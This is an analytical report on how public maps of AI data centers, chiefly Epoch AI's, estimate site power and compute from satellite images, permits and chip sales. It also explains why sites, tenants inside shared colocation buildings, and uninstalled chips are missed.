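# What public maps of AI data centers miss: shared buildings, conversions, scattered sites and hidden tenants

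## How AI data centers are found and measured from public evidence

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses the specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. The largest sites have a capacity of more than a gigawatt, enough to power a city the size of San Diego. Nobody publishes a complete list of AI data centers. Google lists its own data centers, and several databases gather locations from permits and news articles. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that these listings vary in completeness and accuracy. Anyone who wants to know how much AI computing exists, where it is and who controls it has to infer much of the answer from public evidence.

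Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes a map of AI data centers and explains its method. The map covered 13 large American sites when it was launched in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A year later it covers 99, mostly in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that together they hold somewhat under half of the world's deployed AI compute. It counts buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware, stand near each other (as a rule of thumb, under 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. With some exceptions, the map leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it includes planned sites only once construction has started.

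### From a lead to a location

The search for AI data centers starts with leads, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* says come from company announcements, news stories, other databases, social media posts and the institute's older dataset of chip clusters. The researchers also find some sites by accident, such as the new Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park.

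A lead may identify only the county where a data center is located. The researchers first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Knowing that some were in Madison County, they scanned satellite images of the area, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. When scanning fails, they use AI tools to search for documents and often find the address in a permit.

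Three features outside a building, in combination, distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- cooling equipment, which from above looks like rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the walls
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the building
- a substation, where power from the grid arrives

Some designs, including Amazon's standard building, show no obvious cooling fans at all.

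These methods work much better with a lead. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, since the buildings can look too generic, but well suited to following construction at a known location. That assessment comes from someone who had worked on the image annotations for Epoch AI's map.

### What images and documents add

Repeated satellite images of a site show its construction history. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse, at ten meters per pixel, but frequent and clear enough to date land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at 30 centimeters per pixel or better. It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's entry on a campus in Inner Mongolia, relies on the colored smears that turning fans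 leave in a satellite image, water vapor above the cooling towers, and parked cars.

Permits provide some details that overhead images of a building can't show. The most useful is the air quality permit, which data centers normally need because diesel generators pollute. It gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, along with any gas turbines. The application may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner. Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) maintains a public page for such permits, *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers*. Virginia DEQ (2026) describes an application by the data center company Vantage to install 40 emergency generators of 2,750 kilowatts each, plus eight gas turbines, at its site in Sterling. The emergency generators add up to 110 megawatts (MW), but this is only a rough indication of the site's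 size, because backup capacity at the largest AI sites increasingly falls well short of peak load.

An air permit names the applicant, which may be a landlord such as Vantage rather than the tenant. Virginia DEQ issued its *Stationary Source Permit to Construct and Operate* (2023) to Amazon Data Services, which points to Amazon as the company whose machines are inside.

Building filings are better for dates. For example, a state filing for the first site in OpenAI's Stargate program, in Abilene, Texas, gave December 24, 2025 as the expected completion date for four data halls in the second building. Tax agreements and other legal documents sometimes add details.

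Company statements can supply details that no image shows, especially the number of chips, but they need checking. Khazna, which is building a 100 MW data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, reported on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed that even the foundations were unfinished, and the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the steel was not close to complete until around August, though it acknowledged that Khazna may have meant something else by the term. Permits can also differ from what is on the site. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but by April 2025 aerial photographs had shown 35.

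Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* combines all these kinds of evidence, building by building, for one of the best-documented sites in the world. It counts the first building as operational from September 2025 because the developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live and an image showed neatly parked cars beside that building but construction trucks beside the next. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operating. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted that 200 MW was operational, which fits two buildings, and the Abilene entry now dates buildings 3 and 4 to late May. The entry counts buildings 7 and 8, which account for a quarter of the site's recorded compute, as operational from November 1. Oracle had given no date for them, so for now that date is extrapolated from the earlier buildings, which took about seven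 months from a similar stage of construction.

### From cooling equipment to power

The central number in an entry is IT power, the electrical capacity available to servers, networking and storage, excluding cooling, lighting and other overhead. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explained that the team wants to know power first because they can estimate compute and construction cost from it. He added that cooling is a good clue to power. Practically all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the cooling system has to remove.

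From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a model that predicts the capacity of one unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The estimate of IT power is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Dividing by cooling overhead accounts for the heat from power supplies and lights, which a site must remove in addition to the heat from its computing equipment.

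The model did best on a Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. From these, the model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling by the usual industry conversion.

Getting from IT power to the power of the whole facility takes one more factor. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, define power usage effectiveness (PUE) as the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy use of its IT equipment. Epoch AI uses a variant, peak PUE, which compares capacities instead of consumption over time:

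Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Its default value is 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies with very large computing fleets, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) and 1.4 for everyone else.

People often confuse IT power with total facility power. Crusoe (2024) announced 206 MW for two buildings at Abilene, or 103 MW each. Crusoe (2025) announced 1.2 GW for all eight, or 150 MW each. The earlier figure equals the IT power that Epoch AI lists per building, and the later one is close to its estimate of total facility power, 147 MW. The capacity that a company requests from its utility covers the whole facility plus a design margin, as Smith and colleagues note. Actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

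### From power to chips and compute

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips a site holds. Otherwise Epoch AI works backwards from power:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip. Server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the chip. IT overhead accounts for the remaining computing equipment, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a common rack-sized system, the product of the two overheads is 1.74.

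Abilene illustrates the formula because both its power and its chip count are available. Each building has 103 MW of IT power and 50,000 chips, or 2.06 kilowatts per chip. Dividing by 1.74 leaves about 1.2 kilowatts for the chip itself. Disclosed chip counts can be ambiguous, however. Crusoe wrote of up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building, which would literally mean 3.6 million chips, since one NVL72 contains 72. Epoch AI has found that such phrases usually refer to individual chips, and the power figure supports that reading here.

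Because chips differ so much in speed, the map converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that was the industry's standard before the current generation:

H100e = chip quantity × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that number for the H100. The higher value assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs do not use it. At Abilene, each building's 50,000 chips, at roughly 5.04 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, are equivalent to about 127,000 H100e, or about 1,019,000 across eight buildings. This is a theoretical maximum, so it is a poor guide to how much useful work the chips do.

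When nobody has disclosed the chip type, the researchers infer it from who owns the chips and what that company was acquiring one quarter earlier. For example, they assume Google's own TPU chips in a Google building and Nvidia B200s in a Microsoft building that opened in mid-2025. The compute estimate depends heavily on this inference. On the Epoch AI map, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, while Abilene has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. That is 789 H100e per megawatt at New Carlisle and 1,237 at Abilene. If researchers mistook one kind of owner for the other, their compute figure could be off by more than half even with a perfect power estimate.

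### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, this corresponds to a true value between about 71 and 140 MW.

The evidence for that figure is decent but limited. Based on product specifications alone, the cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Its predictions were almost exactly right in the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, and were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value where they had some other kind of reference. But the researchers had tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so we would expect a good fit.

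The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. When the researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausibly high for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the site, without using the cooling model. Independent sources are the main protection against such errors. For Abilene, six sources put total facility power between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the researchers trusted the 147 MW figure most.

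### Landlords, operators, chip owners and users

One data center can have a separate landlord, operator, chip owner and user. The landlord owns the building, the operator runs it, and the user runs AI work on the chips. At Abilene, Crusoe and two investment partners, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, finance the buildings through a joint venture. Crusoe also operates the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. In the first announcement, Crusoe identified the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant", so an outsider could not have learned all this from it.

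Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* describes a similar split. The developer QTS built the site, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI is a "likely" user. In May 2026 two more buildings were under construction on the campus, and Epoch AI did not know whether Microsoft would be their tenant too.

On the map, "owner" means the owner of the chips, who might not own or operate the building. Epoch AI grades each name as confident, likely or speculative. It names an owner for 86 of 96 sites and a user for 71.

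Colocation means renting space, power and cooling in a data center that another company owns and runs. Stream Data Centers, which operates such buildings, distinguishes two kinds. In wholesale colocation, one tenant leases a suite, a hall or an entire building, while in retail colocation, many customers rent racks, cabinets or cages in a shared space. TechTarget's *Retail colocation vs. wholesale data centers* explains that the boundary has softened because owners of massive facilities now rent out large areas of them to individual customers. If one AI company leases a whole building, a count of the rooftop cooling fans indicates that company's capacity, but in a shared building the fans serve every tenant, and the count cannot separate AI chips from a bank's servers.

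### Four kinds of error

A map made this way can contain four kinds of error: researchers can miss a site, misjudge its size, misidentify its occupant, or count sites separately when they work together.

Researchers miss sites mostly because they have no leads to them. Large campuses attract reporters and leave a big footprint, but data centers below 100 MW may never appear in the news or in a database. Epoch AI acknowledges that these smaller sites could add up to a significant amount of compute. Researchers get a site's size wrong when they misread equipment, rely on outdated plans, confuse IT power with facility power, or guess wrong about when a building began to run.

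An error about who occupies a data center is harder to catch, because AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers, often under secret contracts, and satellite images can't show who is using a chip. The chip type often depends on who owns the chips, so naming the wrong owner can also make the compute estimate wrong.

Listing sites separately can mislead even when every entry is correct. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that supports a single training job. The map lists Fairwater Wisconsin, at 446,000 H100e, and Fairwater Atlanta, at 769,000, as two data centers. Atlanta ranks fifth in the world by compute. Counted as one, the two would have about 1.2 million H100e and rank second, behind Colossus 2 in Memphis.

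## How much AI compute the maps leave out

Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026 the sites on its map held 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. At the central estimate, the map leaves out 1.17 times as much compute as it includes (0.54 / 0.46). That ratio is 2.3 at the low end of the interval and 0.27 at the high end.

In late November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. If the unmapped chips are as efficient as the mapped ones, they would need another 17.7 GW, about 21 times the IT power of the Abilene campus. The uncertainty interval runs from 4 to 35 GW. These figures are probably a bit low, because the map leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and older chips need more power for the same compute.

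### Two ways of counting

The percentage comes from dividing one estimate by another:

coverage = compute at mapped sites / compute in all deployed chips

The numerator is a bottom-up estimate that adds up the compute at sites researchers have identified. The denominator is a top-down estimate that starts from the number of chips sold. Both are in H100e.

The sales figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates for the largest chip designers, which don't consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI divides revenue by price. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter and comments on how much came from each chip generation. Prices come from the press and analysts. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for each chip in a GB200 system, so $10 billion of sales could mean 238,000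 to 303,000 chips.

The result can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, Huang's figures work out to about 8 percent more compute than the model's. The compute totals match well, but the prices are further apart. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue gives about $126 billion, or nearly $30,000 per chip.

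The estimates for other companies use different methods. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so the TPU estimate starts from Broadcom's revenue. Amazon has disclosed a total for its Trainium2 chip. For Huawei, the researchers rely on outside analysts. The database also omits some chips, including Meta's in-house MTIA, although Epoch AI notes that Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Such omissions make coverage look slightly better than it is.

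The database counts sold chips that are delivered and ready to install, but some of them may not be running yet. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter when it infers which chips are in a building. Applying the same lag here would mean subtracting the last three months of sales to estimate the compute running today.

A rough check suggests that the two estimates are compatible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative sales at about 16 million H100e by the third quarter of 2025 and 20 million by the end of the year, so about 4 million were sold in the last quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Extending that growth gives about 37 million H100e sold by early September 2026 and deployed by early December. The map's 46 percent would then be 17 million H100e. That is about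 1,130 H100e per megawatt over 15.1 GW, which is between the figures for Amazon's New Carlisle campus (789) and Abilene (1,237). The extrapolation is crude, but it would probably have revealed a large mistake in either estimate.

### Why the interval is so wide

Mistakes about individual sites probably explain little of the interval. A single power estimate can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, but if the errors at 96 sites were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total would be right to within 5 or 10 percent. Errors that many sites share would not cancel. For example, if Microsoft installs new chips later than the researchers think, the compute estimates for many Microsoft buildings will be too high.

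Uncertainty in the sales total matters more. Epoch AI gives most of its sales estimates an interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. An error that large in the total would by itself move coverage from 46 percent to 31 or 69 percent, a range that spans most of the published interval. But the total is probably more certain than a typical entry, because some errors cancel when the entries are added up here too.

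The installation lag adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) models it as half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one. If the 46 percent is based on a one-quarter lag and the stock of chips is growing as it did at the end of 2025, a lag of half a quarter would mean that more chips are running and coverage is 41 percent. A lag of two quarters would raise coverage to 61 percent. This may partly explain why the published interval extends further up than down.

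The numerator and denominator of the coverage ratio are also not fully independent. Epoch AI bases its estimate of xAI's chips on its own analysis of xAI's data centers, and its estimate of Amazon's chips partly on its analysis of Amazon's data centers. To avoid circularity, it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when inferring chip types. But it also uses the large Trainium data centers to set a minimum for its Trainium sales estimates, in which it has the least confidence. If Epoch AI has overestimated New Carlisle, it may have overestimated Amazon's total as well, and the two errors would partly cancel in the ratio.

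### From 15 to 46 percent

Two earlier estimates are available for comparison. The first, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), covers about 500 systems, found mainly through company announcements, a public ranking of supercomputers and records of how notable AI models were trained. To be included, a system needed at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time it started running.

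| Date | Dataset | Entries | Coverage | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues | about 500 systems | 10–20% | all AI supercomputer capacity |
| November 2025 | Epoch AI's map at launch | 13 US sites | about 15% | chips delivered |
| December 2026 | Epoch AI's map | 96 sites | 46% (30–79%) | chips deployed |

Pilz and colleagues covered about 10 percent of the performance of all AI chips produced until 2025, and about 15 percent of the chips held by the largest companies. But they covered about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Coverage of Google's TPUs was especially poor because Google discloses little about where it deploys them.

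At launch, Epoch AI's map had 2.5 million H100e at 13 sites, compared with roughly 15 million delivered to customers. The comparison is now with deployed chips, which would have put the share at launch nearer 20 percent, so most of the rise in share since then is not due to the change in method. By the rough figures above, the mapped sites hold about seven times as much compute as they did 13 months earlier, while the world's deployed stock has not quite tripled. The researchers added more than 80 sites, and the sites already on the map grew. Abilene, for example, went from about 250,000 H100e in September 2025 to more than a million.

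A coverage share is only valid for its own date because the total changes so quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, wrote that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing 15 percent of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 15 percent comes from the launch announcement, which put the total at about 15 million, but the 20.2 million matches the later estimate for the end of 2025. The 2.5 million H100e at the original sites are 12 percent of that later total. The unit is also wrong, since the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Neither error affects the paper's argument much, but quoting the 15 percent today understates the map's coverage by a factor of three.

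### What the unmapped part consists of

Much of the unmapped compute is at sites the maps don't try to cover. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site qualifies if it will have roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower bar outside the United States. At current efficiency, 100 MW is roughly 100,000 H100e. A publicly known building with 30,000 of the latest chips might therefore be too small for the map. Epoch AI doesn't consider its coverage comprehensive even among sites that qualify.

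Old chips can explain only a little of the gap. The sales database does not subtract retired chips, and the map mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. But most of the world's AI compute is recent. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was added that year as in 2024. If the stock was 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, only about 1.7 million date from before 2024. That is less than 5 percent of the estimated stock today, so even if companies had scrapped all of those chips, coverage would rise by only two or three percentage points. Sites that opened before 2024 could still account for much more of the gap if their owners have filled them with newer chips.

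The researchers have also searched the United States most thoroughly, and they have fewer permits to work with in many other countries. But the customs records that Epoch AI analyzed suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. Even if the map had no foreign sites at all, other countries could account for at most 28 of the 54 missing percentage points. Subtracting another 5 points for chips from before 2024 leaves at least 21 points for chips in the United States from 2024 or later. Those points represent nearly 8 million H100e, more than seven times the compute at Abilene.

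This calculation depends on the central estimate. If true coverage is 79 percent, only 21 percent is missing, and foreign sites could account for all of it.

### Chips waiting to be installed

Sales are growing so fast that even a short delay between sale and operation means a large share of all chips sold are not yet running. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The remaining fifth to two fifths of the AI compute sold was in transit, in storage or being installed.

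The coverage estimate should already allow for a typical wait, because its denominator is deployed compute. But if chips wait longer than the researchers assume, some of the chips that are counted as deployed and seem to be missing from the map are still in warehouses.

Epoch AI acknowledges that good evidence on waiting times is scarce. Part of the delay happens before the cloud company receives anything. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server assembler. The servers then have to be built, shipped and installed.

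The most useful source on installation is CoreWeave, a cloud company that mainly rents out Nvidia chips. In May 2025 it disclosed that about three months pass between receiving hardware and earning money from it. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, it said it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwell chips "within weeks". Epoch AI's longer quotation shows that CoreWeave was counting from when it got access to the data center. The chips may have waited for the building before that, so "within weeks" is not necessarily an improvement on three months.

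Epoch AI also estimated how many chips CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed at the end of 2025, but its page gives two incompatible figures. The text gives 79,000, while the page also puts the installed fleet at about 497,000 chips and the total stock at about 520,000, a difference of only 23,000. The lower figure fits the model's inputs better. Epoch assumes CoreWeave held about 40 percent of the chips it needed for the next quarter's 145 to 200 MW, which is 26,000 to 38,000 chips at roughly 2.1 to 2.3 kilowatts each. If the lower figure is right, only around 5 percent of CoreWeave's chips were waiting to be installed, much less than the industry-wide calculation suggests.

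Epoch AI estimates that 74 percent of the compute Meta owned at the end of 2025 was running, with a range of 62 to 91 percent. It got this figure by applying the assumed lag to Meta's purchases, and nobody has counted Meta's idle chips.

There is better evidence that chips sometimes wait for reasons other than routine installation. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many deployments of Nvidia's GB200 systems by months, even after cloud companies had received them. In autumn 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a shortage of buildings with power. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes him on having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", but he didn't say how many chips were waiting. In August 2026 The Guardian used internal documents to estimate that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI accelerators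 installed in mid-2026, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*. Microsoft called the estimates inaccurate.

Companies are unlikely to hold a very large stockpile of uninstalled chips for long. Each chip costs $30,000 or more, so a cloud company that buys a full quarter's supply early has billions of dollars in equipment earning nothing. Companies may do this for a while to secure scarce supply, but Epoch AI argues that persistent bottlenecks would eventually reduce orders. Nvidia's sales have kept growing, which suggests that its customers are installing most of what they buy.

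Using one typical lag for all chips can also overstate the number of idle chips. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If the stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, then 56 percent of all chips sold are running at any time. Assuming that every chip waits a year would put that share at 33 percent.

Unsold chips do not affect coverage because Epoch AI does not include Nvidia's inventory in the total. That inventory was $21 billion at the end of 2025.

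### Known owners, unknown addresses

The owners of the world's AI chips are much easier to identify than the chips' locations. Of the 20.2 million H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten counted at the end of 2025, 15.7 million, or 78 percent, had a named corporate owner. Chinese companies as a group owned another 1.12 million, and other owners held 3.36 million. The 13 sites on the original map held 12 percent of the total. Roughly 13 million H100e had a known owner but no address on that map, although some of those chips had not yet been installed. The map has grown a great deal since then, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the ownership figures, still does not cover location.

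Nobody has tracked these chips from the factory to their owners, so each company's share has to be estimated. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Analysts estimate how that half divides among companies, and Epoch AI adjusts their figures to fit Nvidia's statements and each company's capital spending. For 2025, this gives Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta about 13 percent, and Amazon and Google about 9 percent each. These percentages help estimate the size of a company's fleet, but not its location.

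The maps cover more of some companies' fleets than others. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is at one extreme, because two well-known sites make up nearly its whole fleet. Epoch AI points out that SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of total compute capacity in March 2026, and that a filing in May gave the same figure for its two Colossus sites near Memphis.

Amazon is in between. It disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 were at New Carlisle at the end of 2025. At least one industry analyst claims that a large Amazon site in Mississippi also runs on Trainium. If so, it would add about 300,000 chips, and the two campuses would hold about 70 percent of all Trainium2 chips. This comparison excludes Amazon's many Nvidia chips.

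Google's fleet is much less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company. The largest Google site on the map, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had 637,000 H100e in late November 2026, only about an eighth of that earlier total.

Epoch AI attributes roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute to owners whose fleets nobody has estimated individually. Some of it went to government-backed projects outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" and which brought in 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025. Some was probably smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached the country this way in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The largest part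 may belong to neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. There are at least dozens of them, and apart from CoreWeave, few publish enough for an outsider to estimate even the size of their fleets.

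## Racks rented inside shared colocation buildings

Some of the AI chips without a known address are in shared colocation buildings. Colocation is an ordinary way to house AI hardware. Nvidia's *DGX-Ready Colocation Data Centers* describes the company's program for certifying colocation sites around the world to host its DGX servers. A colocation tenant brings its own servers, but the landlord supplies nearly everything that researchers look for in overhead images.

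### One set of equipment for every tenant

The QTS building at 1025 Jefferson Street in Atlanta is a useful example because both its total capacity and the size of one AI cluster inside it are public. QTS's data sheet for the building (2024) lists 72 MW of critical power, the industry's term for IT power. The building stands on a 95-acre campus with three substations and more than 278 MW of critical capacity. QTS feeds the building from more than one substation for redundancy, so researchers can't assign a substation to one building, let alone to one tenant.

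The cooling plant and the generators belong to the landlord too. Counting cooling units gives at best the IT power of the whole building, and researchers would need one more number to get to a tenant:

IT power of one tenant = IT power of the building × the tenant's share

A tenant could use anywhere from almost none to all of the building's power, and satellite images can't narrow that range. Counting the cooling units does set an upper limit, since a tenant can't use more power than the building can cool.

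Building filings, like air permits, tend to describe the landlord's project. For example, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) covers a $300 million QTS building in Dallas County. It gives the address, dates and floor area (470,000 square feet). The description of the work mentions data center space on both floors, but not whose servers will go there.

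Landlords seldom volunteer their tenants' names. When QTS opened the Atlanta building, it announced leases totaling more than 16 MW with two existing hyperscale customers, according to Daily Host News' *QTS Announces Official Opening of Second Mega Data Center*, but it named neither. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point out that even the tenants may not know who their neighbors are. They consider this a security risk because an American AI company could be training models one rack away from a Chinese competitor.

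A new AI tenant may also leave the outside of the building unchanged. A server with eight H100 chips uses at most about 10.2 kilowatts, according to Nvidia, so a rack with two of them needs about 20 kilowatts of cooling. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, says ordinary air conditioning along the edges of a room can generally cool up to 20 to 25 kilowatts per rack if airflow is well managed, or 10 to 15 in older systems. A landlord with spare power and cooling could therefore put H100 servers in a hall designed for other customers without installing anything on the roof.

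Newer systems are harder to fit into these buildings. At the power per chip that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, a GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 130 kilowatts, far too much for this kind of air conditioning. The landlord would have to bring liquid cooling to the racks, and that conversion is more likely to leave traces outside the building.

### Cages, halls and whole buildings

How badly the method fails depends on how much of a building one company rents.

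Retail colocation is the hardest case for public maps. Data Center Map's *QTS Atlanta 1 DC2* lists everything from partial cabinets to cages, suites and custom-built space in the Atlanta building, so small retail customers and large wholesale tenants can share it. QTS had about 250 customers on the campus when it opened the building. If one of them filled a cage with 50 H100 servers, the 400 chips would need about 0.6 MW, less than 1 percent of the building's capacity. An estimate of the building's IT power could easily be off by 20 MW, more than thirty times what the cage would use.

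A wholesale tenant that rents a whole hall is sometimes easier to measure, because some buildings have separate cooling units for each hall. At Microsoft's SAT14 data center in San Antonio, Epoch AI judged that two halls of the first building were running by July 2024, partly because their chillers were in place. A year later, workers were still installing chillers for the last hall. These details appear in a copy of Epoch AI's dataset published by Globaïa (2026). Microsoft owns the chips in these halls, but the same approach would work for a rented hall if researchers knew which hall the tenant had. It wouldn't work where one chilled-water system serves the whole building.

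Buildings leased to a single company are much easier to map. In Norway, the landlord Bulk Infrastructure announced construction of a 42 MW building in early 2024, and later said that CoreWeave's AI deployment would be running by summer 2025. The building looked operational in an image from July 2025. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave had leased all 42 MW and inferred that the building held about 20,000 B200 chips, or 51,000 H100e. The assumption is reasonable because the dates match, but if CoreWeave had leased only half of the building, the true figures would be half as large. If the sole tenant of a building has not been publicly named, researchers can still measure the capacity and list the occupant as unknown.

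At one site in Melbourne, researchers know the tenant but not its share of the building. Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company, announced that it had ordered 18,500 GB300 chips for a project there called Southgate, which occupies part of a larger building. In May 2026, Epoch AI (2026) counted 53 chillers on the roof, up from 30 the previous October, and concluded that this was more than the announced chips needed. It listed only the disclosed chips (18,400 by its count), which gives 41 MW and about 46,000 H100e.

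This seems like the right choice, but it could make the entry too low. The extra chillers might serve other customers, allow for future growth, or already be cooling unannounced Firmus chips, and these cases would look the same from above.

### How much capacity companies lease

Three firms that study the data center market have published leasing figures for the end of 2025. The figures cover all computing, not just AI.

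The broadest estimate is in Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026), which puts hyperscalers at 48 percent of the world's data center capacity. They own almost 60 percent of that capacity and lease the rest. Colocation for other customers makes up another 20 percent of the world's capacity, and the remaining 32 percent is in data centers that businesses run on their own premises.

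Multiplying the first two numbers shows that hyperscalers lease a little over 19 percent of the world's capacity. Adding the other colocation brings the leased share to about 39 percent. Shah and Feldman put colocation much lower, at roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. Their figure matches Synergy's for other customers, so it probably leaves out the capacity that hyperscalers lease, which is about the same size.

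DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026) puts about a third of ten hyperscalers' live capacity in colocation facilities, up from a sixth eight years earlier. For capacity that is committed or under construction, the share is 44 percent. The live share was around 40 percent for Microsoft, 30 percent for Amazon, 20 percent for Google and 12 percent for Meta, while Oracle, CoreWeave, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were at or close to 100 percent. DC Byte sells data on this market to landlords and investors, so it has a commercial interest in presenting leasing as important and hard to follow.

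The property firm JLL counted 39 GW of installed capacity in North America, of which 19 GW was leased colocation and 20 GW was owned by hyperscalers, according to a summary in Data Center Frontier's *JLL* (2026).

| Source | Region | Capacity counted | Leased share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy Research Group | World | Hyperscalers | Just over 40% |
| DC Byte | World | Ten hyperscalers | About 34% |
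| Data Center Frontier (JLL's figures) | North America | Hyperscaler-owned capacity plus colocation for all tenants | 49% |

These shares differ mostly because they measure different things. JLL's 19 GW includes space rented by banks, hospitals and media companies, so the 49 percent covers more than hyperscalers' leases. Synergy's figures give about 58 percent for the world if on-premises data centers are excluded to match JLL's basis. North America's share may be lower because, as DC Byte notes, hyperscalers until recently tended to build more of their own capacity in their largest markets.

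The gap between Synergy and DC Byte is smaller and could come from which companies each one counts. The smaller hyperscalers lease almost everything, so a longer list of companies would tend to have a higher leased share.

None of these figures reveals how much AI compute is in shared buildings, and I'm not aware of anyone who has measured that.

Leased space is often easy to map. Oracle leases nearly all of its capacity, yet the map covers its chips at Abilene in detail. AI chips also need more power and cooling per rack than most cloud servers, so their split between owned and leased buildings may differ. The company figures are still a rough guide to where maps will have gaps. Other things being equal, Microsoft's chips should be harder to locate than Meta's.

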